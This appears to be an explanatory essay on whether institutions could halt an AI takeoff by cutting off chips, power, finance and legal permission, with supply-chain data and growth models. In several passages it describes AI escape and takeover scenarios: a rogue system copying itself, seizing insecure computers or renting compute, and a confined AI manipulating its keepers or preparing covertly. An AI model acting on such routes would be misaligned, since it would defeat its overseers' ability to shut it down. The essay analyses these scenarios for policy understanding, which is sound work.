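# Could Governments and Other Institutions Halt an AI Takeoff by Cutting Off Its Resources?

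## The question and the two opposing arguments

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement and capability rises far faster than before. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a system that is good enough at it could help build a better system, which could then do more of the work on its successor. People who take this possibility seriously have argued for decades about how fast the process would go, whether it would slow to a stop by itself, and whether anybody could stop it.

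One argument is that institutions alarmed by a takeoff could halt it by withholding the resources it needs. AI runs on computer chips, electricity, money and legal permission, and governments, large firms, investors and armed forces control most of the supply. The counterargument is that a takeoff might need nothing more than its makers already have, or that the system might get its own resources before anyone acted. Each argument combines several claims about engineering, politics and speed.

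### The terms

Elites are the people and organizations that control large resources: governments, major firms, investors and armed forces. Elites block a takeoff when they try to stop it by denying it an input it needs, such as chips, power, network access, money or legal permission.

Compute is the computing capacity used for AI, usually measured in specialised chips or calculations performed. Developers use it for training and inference. In training, a large number of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy.

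Some of these inputs are easier to withhold than others. Chips are physical objects, so whoever has them can lock them up. Electricity has to be delivered continuously, so a supplier can cut off a customer at short notice, even one that already owns all the chips it needs. Model weights are harder to withhold because someone who seizes one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

### Two different tasks

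A project is an AI effort that people inside a company or state still run. It has an address, a payroll, a power contract and managers. A government does not need to understand the technology to stop a project, because it can order the managers to stop and punish them, including with prison, if they refuse.

A rogue system is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator. If it has copied itself to other machines, there may be no manager whom a government can order to shut it down. Stopping it may be politically easier than stopping a system that a company still controls, since a company has less reason to defend a system it has lost. But it is much harder in practice, because authorities must find the machines, get each owner to act (perhaps under several countries' laws), and deal with copies that nobody has found.

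The two tasks are not always clearly distinct. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature, found that most writers use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer oversee or constrain a system. It adds that control is relative, since one group may have lost it while another still has it, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A laboratory might therefore lose control of a system that still runs on the laboratory's own chips, while the electricity company, or a technician at the breaker, could still cut its power. Such a system is rogue by definition, but in practice it is about as easy to stop as a project. Stopping it becomes hard once it no longer depends on any one supplier.

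### The takeoff argument and its escape clause

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which someone would have to pay for and house, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

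Good's best-known line is that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, but the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quotes it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises. He argued that there will be human-level AI, soon after that AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

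Chalmers sorted defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, including shortages of energy, money and what he called other social resources. Motivational defeaters are cases of not wanting to go on or of wanting to stop others, and they include active prevention by legal, financial and military means. The blocking argument combines the two, because elites who do not want a takeoff would cause the shortage that ends it. The argument is consistent with Chalmers's conclusion, which already allows for such exceptions, and adds the claim that people could and would bring one about. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but found it "far from obvious" that there would be any.

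### The blocking argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeoff needs further resources, beyond those the project or system already has in hand.
2. Institutions hold those resources.
3. The holders would notice the takeoff in time to act.
4. Having noticed, they would choose to refuse.
5. Refusal would work.

Therefore institutions would halt the takeoff.

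"Further resources" has to include next month's electricity as well as new chips, or the first premise would be false of any project that had finished building its data centre. The fourth premise is needed because the conclusion is about what institutions would do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on them. It can be left out if the question is only whether they have the power to halt a takeoff.

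The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. Institutions have nothing to refuse if a takeoff needs no more resources, and their refusal makes no difference if other people hold the resources or the system can take them. Institutions that do hold the resources won't use their power if they notice the takeoff too late, or if they notice but prefer to let it continue. Refusal also won't halt the takeoff if the project or system can get around it. Even if the argument fails, the takeoff might not succeed, because war or diminishing returns might end it without anyone in authority acting to stop it.

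### The counterargument, premise by premise

Most of the denials appear in some form in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects a blog dispute from late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. ("Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.) Hanson, the sceptic, described Yudkowsky's view in terms that bear on several of the premises. As he read Yudkowsky, a single AI could grow within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to overwhelmingly strong, it would need little from the rest of the world, and there would be no "weak but visible moment" at which others could destroy it.

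**A takeoff needs nothing further.** This is the claim behind the software-only takeoff, in which better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips do all the work. The debate contains a good reason to doubt it. A group that writes better software still gets its hardware and electricity from outsiders, so its discoveries speed up only a part of what it depends on. Kaj Sotala, who wrote the summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, expressed this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on one capability, and that capability improves *n*-fold, overall performance improves by a factor of

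1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If half of a project's progress depends on software, and the software becomes a thousand times better, the whole project moves about twice as fast. If 90% depends on software, it moves about ten times as fast, and if 99.9% does, about five hundred times. Anyone who expects an enormous acceleration on fixed hardware must therefore believe that *f* is very close to one. But a tenfold speed-up would be enough to cause alarm, so the formula alone is not enough to defend the first premise.

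Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature peter out because they run short of something such as energy. But he thought that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of improving machines, and that the machines would probably find new ways to exploit energy. His reply addresses how much energy exists, but not whether those who have plenty of it might refuse to sell it.

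**Institutions are not the only source of resources.** Yudkowsky imagined a fairly capable AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then studies the code of operating systems and network equipment, finds the flaws, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Alternatively, it finds paid work in almost unlimited demand, rents computing power, and uses half of it to earn the rent. He called such an event a "resource bonanza".

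His numbers are more modest than the story. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might bring only a tenfold gain in speed. That alone would cut fifty years to five, which still leaves plenty of time for others to notice. The rest of the case depends on improvements compounding, with each later one also running on the larger stock of machines and so being more likely to lead to the next. Hanson and Yudkowsky offer no measurement of whether that would happen, and Yudkowsky said he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively.

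**Nobody notices in time.** The scenario of secret growth comes from Hanson, the sceptic. He asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The firm may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to grow in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

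Hanson thought history was discouraging. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. By Hanson's account, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had improved only a small part of the work, since nobody could rewrite the parts of the brain that do the thinking. The team dispersed when Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, so the episode is also an example of a self-improvement project that ended when its funding was cut, although the funders were not trying to prevent a takeoff.

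If a real UberTool existed, its secrecy would refute only the third of the five premises. Vinge went further and supposed that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Hanson's reply, in effect, was that information leaks. Farming and industry spread to competitors much more readily than earlier innovations had, mainly because, he thought, people had become better able to learn what others were doing. Leaks to competitors make it more likely that a government will be warned, though they don't guarantee it.

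**Those who control the resources would not cut them off.** Vinge argued this most forcefully in the early literature. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

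Chalmers heard much the same argument at West Point, the American military academy, when he asked cadets and staff whether their government might try to prevent AI at or beyond the human level. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. This one conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it shows people inside an armed force reasoning as Vinge had predicted. Neither Vinge nor the people at West Point considered an agreement that would bind all the rivals, and the argument is much weaker if such an agreement is possible.

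One argument is that refusing an AI resources would fail because the AI could move too fast for the institutions trying to stop it. Yudkowsky listed an outside force that imposes limits among the things that might keep one competitor from dominating the rest, but added that its success would depend on how well and how fast it could monitor and enforce. Vinge's best-known illustration also concerns speed, though it is about keeping a superhuman machine locked up. In it, you are confined to your house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly than you, so a year of your thought takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your time, you would think of some "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free.

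The illustration assumes that the masters keep talking to the prisoner. Cutting the power doesn't require them to, so the story is a stronger argument against supervising an AI than against blocking its resources. It regains some force if the machine can influence its keepers before they decide to cut the power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later built this possibility into a scenario of takeover in phases, in which the AI prepares covertly before it acts openly. Chalmers pointed out, in the blockers' favour, that an advanced AI that is not the first of its kind may face controls imposed by other advanced AIs. The resources that elites command could therefore come to include AI systems.

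### Why the structure matters

An argument that depends on five premises can easily fail even when each of them looks sound. If each premise has a 90 per cent probability of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all five are true is only 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to 33 per cent. Being 90 per cent confident of the conclusion would require about 98 per cent for each premise. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

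To stop a single project, blockers need to cut off only one indispensable input. If they can't control chips but can control electricity, electricity is enough. But to prevent a takeoff, they must stop every project that could produce one. For each project, somebody must be able and willing to deny it some indispensable input, and a single exception in a single country may be enough for a takeoff to happen. Advocates of blocking tend to have a single project in mind, while Vinge was plainly thinking about all of them.

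### What counts as halting

"Halt" can mean at least four things. A delay moves the takeoff to a later date. A cap holds capability at some level for as long as somebody enforces the limit. A reversal removes existing capability, for example by switching off chips and deleting weights. A permanent stop prevents the takeoff from ever happening.

Much of the disagreement above shrinks once we ask which of these four a writer means. Chalmers doubted only that prevention could succeed "indefinitely", so his doubt concerns permanent stops. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a twenty-year ban would not affect his conclusion. Someone who wanted twenty years to make AI safer would consider the same ban a success. Vinge's claim that a ban hands the technology to someone else is also compatible with delay, if that someone is some way behind. But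 on Yudkowsky's timetable of weeks, a government that took three months to obtain a court order would achieve none of the four.

The standard also depends on whether the task is to stop a project or a rogue system. For a project, a year's delay may be worth having, and inspectors could in principle check compliance with a cap. For a rogue system, a cap means confining it to certain machines, and a reversal means deleting every running copy. A permanent stop also requires dealing with stored copies, because a person or another system could load the weights from a forgotten disk and start the system again.

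## What an AI project depends on and who controls it

The second premise of the blocking argument is that institutions hold the resources a takeoff would need. The main ones are chips, the equipment and memory needed to make them, electricity, data-centre sites, network access, money, skilled staff and legal standing. Control over these resources varies widely. A handful of companies supply the whole world with leading chips, while an electricity company can refuse only the customers on its own grid.

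### Chips and the companies that make them

AI chips are processors built to perform the huge number of parallel calculations that AI models require. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia-designed chips provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Most of these companies have their chips manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. According to MacroPolo, a think-tank archive, Samsung is the only other company able to make the most advanced chips at scale.

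TSMC also depends on a few suppliers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

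The paper advocates a worldwide halt, so its view that one is feasible may be biased, but China's experience supports that view. Huawei has had to make its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and it is short of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

Some of these suppliers could halt growth faster than others. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it owns, and only its expansion would suffer. If TSMC stopped production, the effect would reach data centres within months, since Epoch AI assumes in its models that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. Cutting off high-bandwidth memory would be the most selective measure, hitting AI hard while sparing most phones and laptops. Epoch AI found that in 2025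 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon.

Any one of these companies, or its government, could interrupt production for everybody. Supplying some customers but not others is harder, because the suppliers have to agree on whom to refuse and then find out where each chip ends up. The United States cannot do this alone. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* concludes that it could not secure the AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation.

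### How long the existing chips would last

Chips keep working after deliveries stop. Estimates of their useful life vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Experts told CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that a chip can train large models for between 18 months and three years, then do lighter work for several more years. Epoch AI measured the time from each leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years.

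Competition explains much of this turnover. Developers replace chips that still work because newer ones do more computation per dollar and per watt. If nobody could buy newer chips, owners would run the old ones until they broke.

How long the stock lasted would then depend on the failure rate. David Bader, a professor of data science, says in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) that about 9% of these chips fail each year, which would leave half of them working after seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher rate of 0.3 a year, which would halve the stock in a little over two years. That rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips ran for an average of about 2.8 years before failing.

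In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke draws the opposite lesson from Titan. He looked only at the best-cooled part of the machine, to exclude the effects of poor cooling. Over 95% of the chips there survived three years. After six years, over 90% had survived in the coolest positions and over 60% in the warmest. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

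Newer chips draw more power than Titan's did, so none of these rates applies directly to them. Still, a cut-off would probably take two to seven years to halve the world's stock of chips. Most of that stock is also young. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the chips sold in the past twelve months make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold. Stopping new chips would cap the world's AI hardware within months, but it would reduce what developers can already do only very slowly.

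### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the best available test of withholding chips from a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's.

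Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases, with a median guess that a quarter of all diversion becomes public, and got about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each seemed to handle, and got about 700,000.

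The two results overlap, but each has a weakness. The detection rate in the first could be anything from 10% to 80%. The second takes part of its method from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Its rough agreement with that estimate is therefore not independent confirmation.

Separately, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A later, higher estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The outlet converted that into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips. SemiAnalysis gave no chip count of its own, so its figure is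 hard to compare with Epoch AI's.

The smugglers' methods were often crude. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of routing $510 million worth of equipment to China. The employees allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged a group with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle 74 servers, each about the size of a refrigerator. Local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell, often did the inspections. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

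The controls have had some success in keeping a rival behind. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But their record is poor by the stricter standard of preventing a takeoff. The median estimate of smuggled compute is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, so smuggled compute alone could equip a serious project.

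The buyers did have advantages that a rogue system would lack. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so dealers could trade openly, and the customers had buildings to house the chips. Enforcement was also weak, as the US Justice Department had brought only about six cases. It might improve if governments adopted proposals to make chips report their location or use.

### Electricity, sites and networks

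A data centre's only reserve of electricity is its backup power. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, as the largest data centre, with a computing load of 1,246 megawatts. The 99 data centres Epoch AI tracks could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

Some companies generate their own power, usually with gas turbines, but they then need fuel deliveries and air-quality permits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calculates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel would take about one tank truck a day, and 200,000 chips about twenty. Deliveries on that scale would be hard to hide for long.

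No supplier controls the world's electricity the way TSMC controls chips. A developer refused power in one place can build in another, and the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The industry has also been short of chips rather than power, as TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, acknowledged on an earnings call reported by Stratechery. Refusing electricity would therefore stop a known site quickly, but it would not work well against the whole industry unless many governments did it together.

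AI data centres are generally conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them in satellite images by their rooftop cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations. It estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest includes compute at large uncatalogued sites and many smaller ones. Some large data centres are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard building, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

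Local authorities control new construction through building, water and air-quality permits. Refusing a permit doesn't close a site that is already built, so closing one requires ordering its operator to shut it down or using force.

Several leading AI developers depend most immediately on the companies that rent them computing hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. A single cloud company could take away much of either developer's capacity by cutting off access.

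But a project that loses its cloud provider could try to rent from another. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so a developer of its size would need roughly a fifth of that pool. Other customers presumably rent much of the pool already. A smaller project could move more easily.

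Telecoms and cloud companies control network access. A training run inside one data centre can continue without an outside connection once the data is there, so disconnecting a developer would cut off its customers and revenue before it stopped its research. But a run spread over several distant sites needs the links between them.

People can also use chips over a network when those chips cannot be shipped to their country. American export rules used to restrict only where a chip was shipped, so a customer in Shenzhen could lawfully use Nvidia chips in Malaysia remotely. The Straits Times reports that Washington has since moved to close this gap.

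### Money, staff and legal standing

A frontier AI project needs a great deal of money, which comes from investors, lenders, parent companies and customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

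Lenders may be gaining influence. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big cloud owners would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would push them towards outside finance. But in a later study of Anthropic, Epoch judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. No one has a monopoly on finance either, and a state could pay if private investors withdrew.

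How long a project could survive without new money depends on whether it rents or owns its data centers. A renter has to keep paying for them, while an owner has already paid the largest cost. Servers and network equipment account for about $26 billion of the $38 billion needed for each gigawatt of computing load, according to Epoch AI. Withdrawing finance would therefore stop an owner's expansion long before it closed a finished site.

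Skilled staff are scarce, though nobody knows exactly how scarce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people can improve frontier algorithms, but notes that a conservative estimate would be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Researchers control their own skills and labor. A government can forbid them to do certain work, but it cannot take back what they know, and they can emigrate. If AI systems learn to do the research, restrictions on people will matter much less.

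Legal standing is the permission to operate, sign contracts, hold a bank account and obtain export licences. Only governments can grant it, and a project cannot stockpile it in case they revoke it. Revocation also cuts off other resources, because law-abiding suppliers, banks and employees will stop dealing with a banned project. It is not effective where people are willing to break the law or where another state's law applies, as the trade in smuggled chips shows.

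### Training a model and running it

Most of the control described so far is over training. In *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI.

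The gap comes from the amount of arithmetic involved. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token in the training data, while running the model takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, the ratio is

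6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*.

Training a model on ten trillion tokens takes as much computation as generating thirty trillion tokens with it. A developer has to finish training within months, so it spreads the work over a vast number of chips. A user who wants one answer at a time needs little more than enough fast memory to hold the model's weights.

Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them could hold the weights. Epoch AI gives a figure of about 1,000 watts per chip at full load, so the thirteen chips would draw about 13 kilowatts. A training run on 100,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, before counting the cooling. A satellite can photograph the training site's substation and rows of cooling units, while the smaller machine could sit in an ordinary office building.

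A government could therefore control every site large enough for frontier training and still not control who runs a finished model. To do that, it would have to extend its inspections from a few hundred large sites to every small cluster that could hold the model's weights, and account for every copy of them.

Barnett calls verified deletion of an AI model an unsolved problem, because copies exist on many machines before anyone has stolen or released anything. Developers train a model as many simultaneous instances on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints along the way. A developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could extract one. Even an honest state that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be prohibitively difficult.

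Running a model on a large scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly half its compute in 2025, about as much as all its research and training. Whoever controls the large data centres can therefore limit how many copies run and how much work they do, even if they can't stop a few copies running elsewhere. Barnett also acknowledges that the gap may narrow. Some models become more capable when they compute for longer before answering, and if dangerous capability required very long computation, only large clusters could supply it.

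Control over training weakens as better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. At the high end, it would need fewer than 30. The range is too wide for a government to predict with much confidence how long it has, but even at the slow rate, such training would eventually be possible on clusters too small for anyone to notice.

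### Published weights

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. The best of these open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Once thousands of people have the weights, no institution controls them, and a government that bans them can only punish the users it catches. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running such a model if it is small enough for an unmonitored cluster. He is more hopeful when a developer has shared the weights with only a limited group, because authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, though they could not easily verify that they had succeeded.

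The second premise is therefore largely false for existing open models. Institutions can still withhold the large clusters needed to run very many copies or train a much better successor, but they cannot withhold the models themselves. Their exclusive control over finished models covers only the most recent few months of progress.

Developers still need chips to make the next open model, however. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have released some of the strongest open models, and an analyst quoted by The Straits Times says that Chinese vendors still train on cutting-edge Nvidia hardware. A White House adviser said that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The lag of a few months therefore depends partly on how well those who control chips enforce their refusals to supply them. It would probably grow if they stopped the smuggling and remote rental,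 and it could shrink if a leading developer published its best model.

The lag also limits how long a government can wait to act. If a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, an open model with the same capability may follow within months unless someone prevents its training or release. Before that release, a government can deal with a few companies at known addresses, but afterward it would have to find everyone who had kept a copy and had the hardware to run it.

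## Whether a takeoff needs more resources than the project already has

Installed chips would keep working for years after deliveries stopped, so a ban on new chips would halt a takeoff only if the takeoff needed more of them. The first premise of the blocking argument is that a takeoff would need further resources. This is true of electricity, which every project needs continuously. The dispute is over whether a project with steady power and a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its AI, and how fast.

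### Three kinds of takeoff

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems write better training algorithms, generate better training data and find better ways to use finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build more factories and run them.

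The three authors expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Chip research would follow, and physical production would come last. The earlier loops would probably keep running when the later ones began, so the three kinds of takeoff involve software alone, software and chip research, or all three loops. The table gives the authors' "very rough" numbers for what each would need. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so an algorithm that does the same work with half the calculations doubles it.

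| Takeoff | What it needs from outside | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Power and upkeep for existing chips | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Also chip designers, equipment makers and existing factories | Many months to make new chips in quantity | About 75% | About 10^18-fold |
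| Full-stack | Also mines, builders, energy suppliers and new factories | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | About 10^23-fold |

The percentages leave out regulation and conflict, so they apply only if nobody tries to block a takeoff. They are also higher for the kinds of takeoff that depend more on outsiders. A full-stack takeoff is the most likely to accelerate, but it would take years and need the cooperation of much of the industrial economy. An AI-technology takeoff would need somebody to manufacture the new designs, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about twelve months. A software-only takeoff is the one kind that could happen entirely inside buildings the project already occupies.

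The three could also happen in sequence. In one scenario the authors find plausible, a software takeoff stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain, and further progress has to wait for new hardware. Institutions that missed the first phase would then get a second chance to block the takeoff. In another, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in designing and making chips. Chip suppliers could still refuse to provide chips, but they would be dealing with a far more capable system.

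Even a software takeoff takes time. Davidson and colleagues think a jump to superintelligence within days is now very unlikely, because training a new model takes about three months. Some improvements to finished models take much less time, so this delay does not apply to every step.

### How the software loop could accelerate

Economists who study research use a simple model that fits the software loop. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much a given chip can accomplish with it, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

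growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

With human researchers, *R* rises only when somebody hires more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than one.

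If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then *r* is 1.2. The growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.1, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three, and all ten take about three years and nine months. Taken literally, the model then produces infinitely many doublings within seven and a half years. No real process could do that, but a trillionfold limit like the one in the table would allow about forty.

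If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Ten doublings starting at the same six-month pace would take almost seven years. The two sides of the threshold differ completely in the long run, but the time they take to reach the first thousandfold improvement differs by less than a factor of two, so either might alarm a government.

For that reason, the starting pace may matter more than *r*. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a much larger number of AI ones could speed up progress sharply at first, even if every later doubling took longer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's central estimate in March 2025 that a software takeoff would fit three years of AI progress into one before it ran into other limits. He thought ten years in one was possible.

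### The compute bottleneck

This simple model assumes that thinking is the only input to research. AI researchers also run experiments, which use chips too. A system that produced a million promising ideas a day would still have to test which ones worked, and fixed hardware would limit how many it could test.

To include this, let research need both AI labour, *L*, and experimental compute, *C*. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, each input is of little use without the other. If σ is 0.5 and the two have equal weight, the formula is

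*R* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*).

If both inputs start at 1, so that *R* is also 1, and *C* stays fixed, doubling the labour raises *R* to 1.33. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, a hundred times to 1.98, and no amount of labour raises it past 2. With λ = 0.6, research at that ceiling is only about 1.5 times as fast as at the start. After that, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so with β = 0.5 each doubling of *A* takes about 41% longer than the one before.

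If σ is exactly 1, *R* is the square root of *L* × *C*. Research then has no ceiling, since a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research. But research effort now rises only with the square root of *A*, so the growth rate accelerates only if half of λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it doesn't, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace experiments, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β.

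Whitfill and Wu (2025) derived these conditions in general form in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They point out that if σ is below one, a software takeoff can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Freezing chips and seizing them

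Suppose a government stops the supply of new chips. If σ is below one, the freeze slows progress however clever the AI becomes, because the compute available for experiments stays fixed. If σ and *r* are both above one, the takeoff continues on the chips already installed, though without the growth that extra hardware would have added.

Under a worldwide freeze, a single project could also still increase the number of chips it uses for research. A developer that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could roughly double its research hardware by no longer serving them. With λ = 0.6, research would become about one and a half times as fast, but the developer could do this only once and would lose most of its revenue. It could also rent or buy chips from others. So even when experiments are a bottleneck, a project would have some room to expand its research hardware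 before the freeze limited it.

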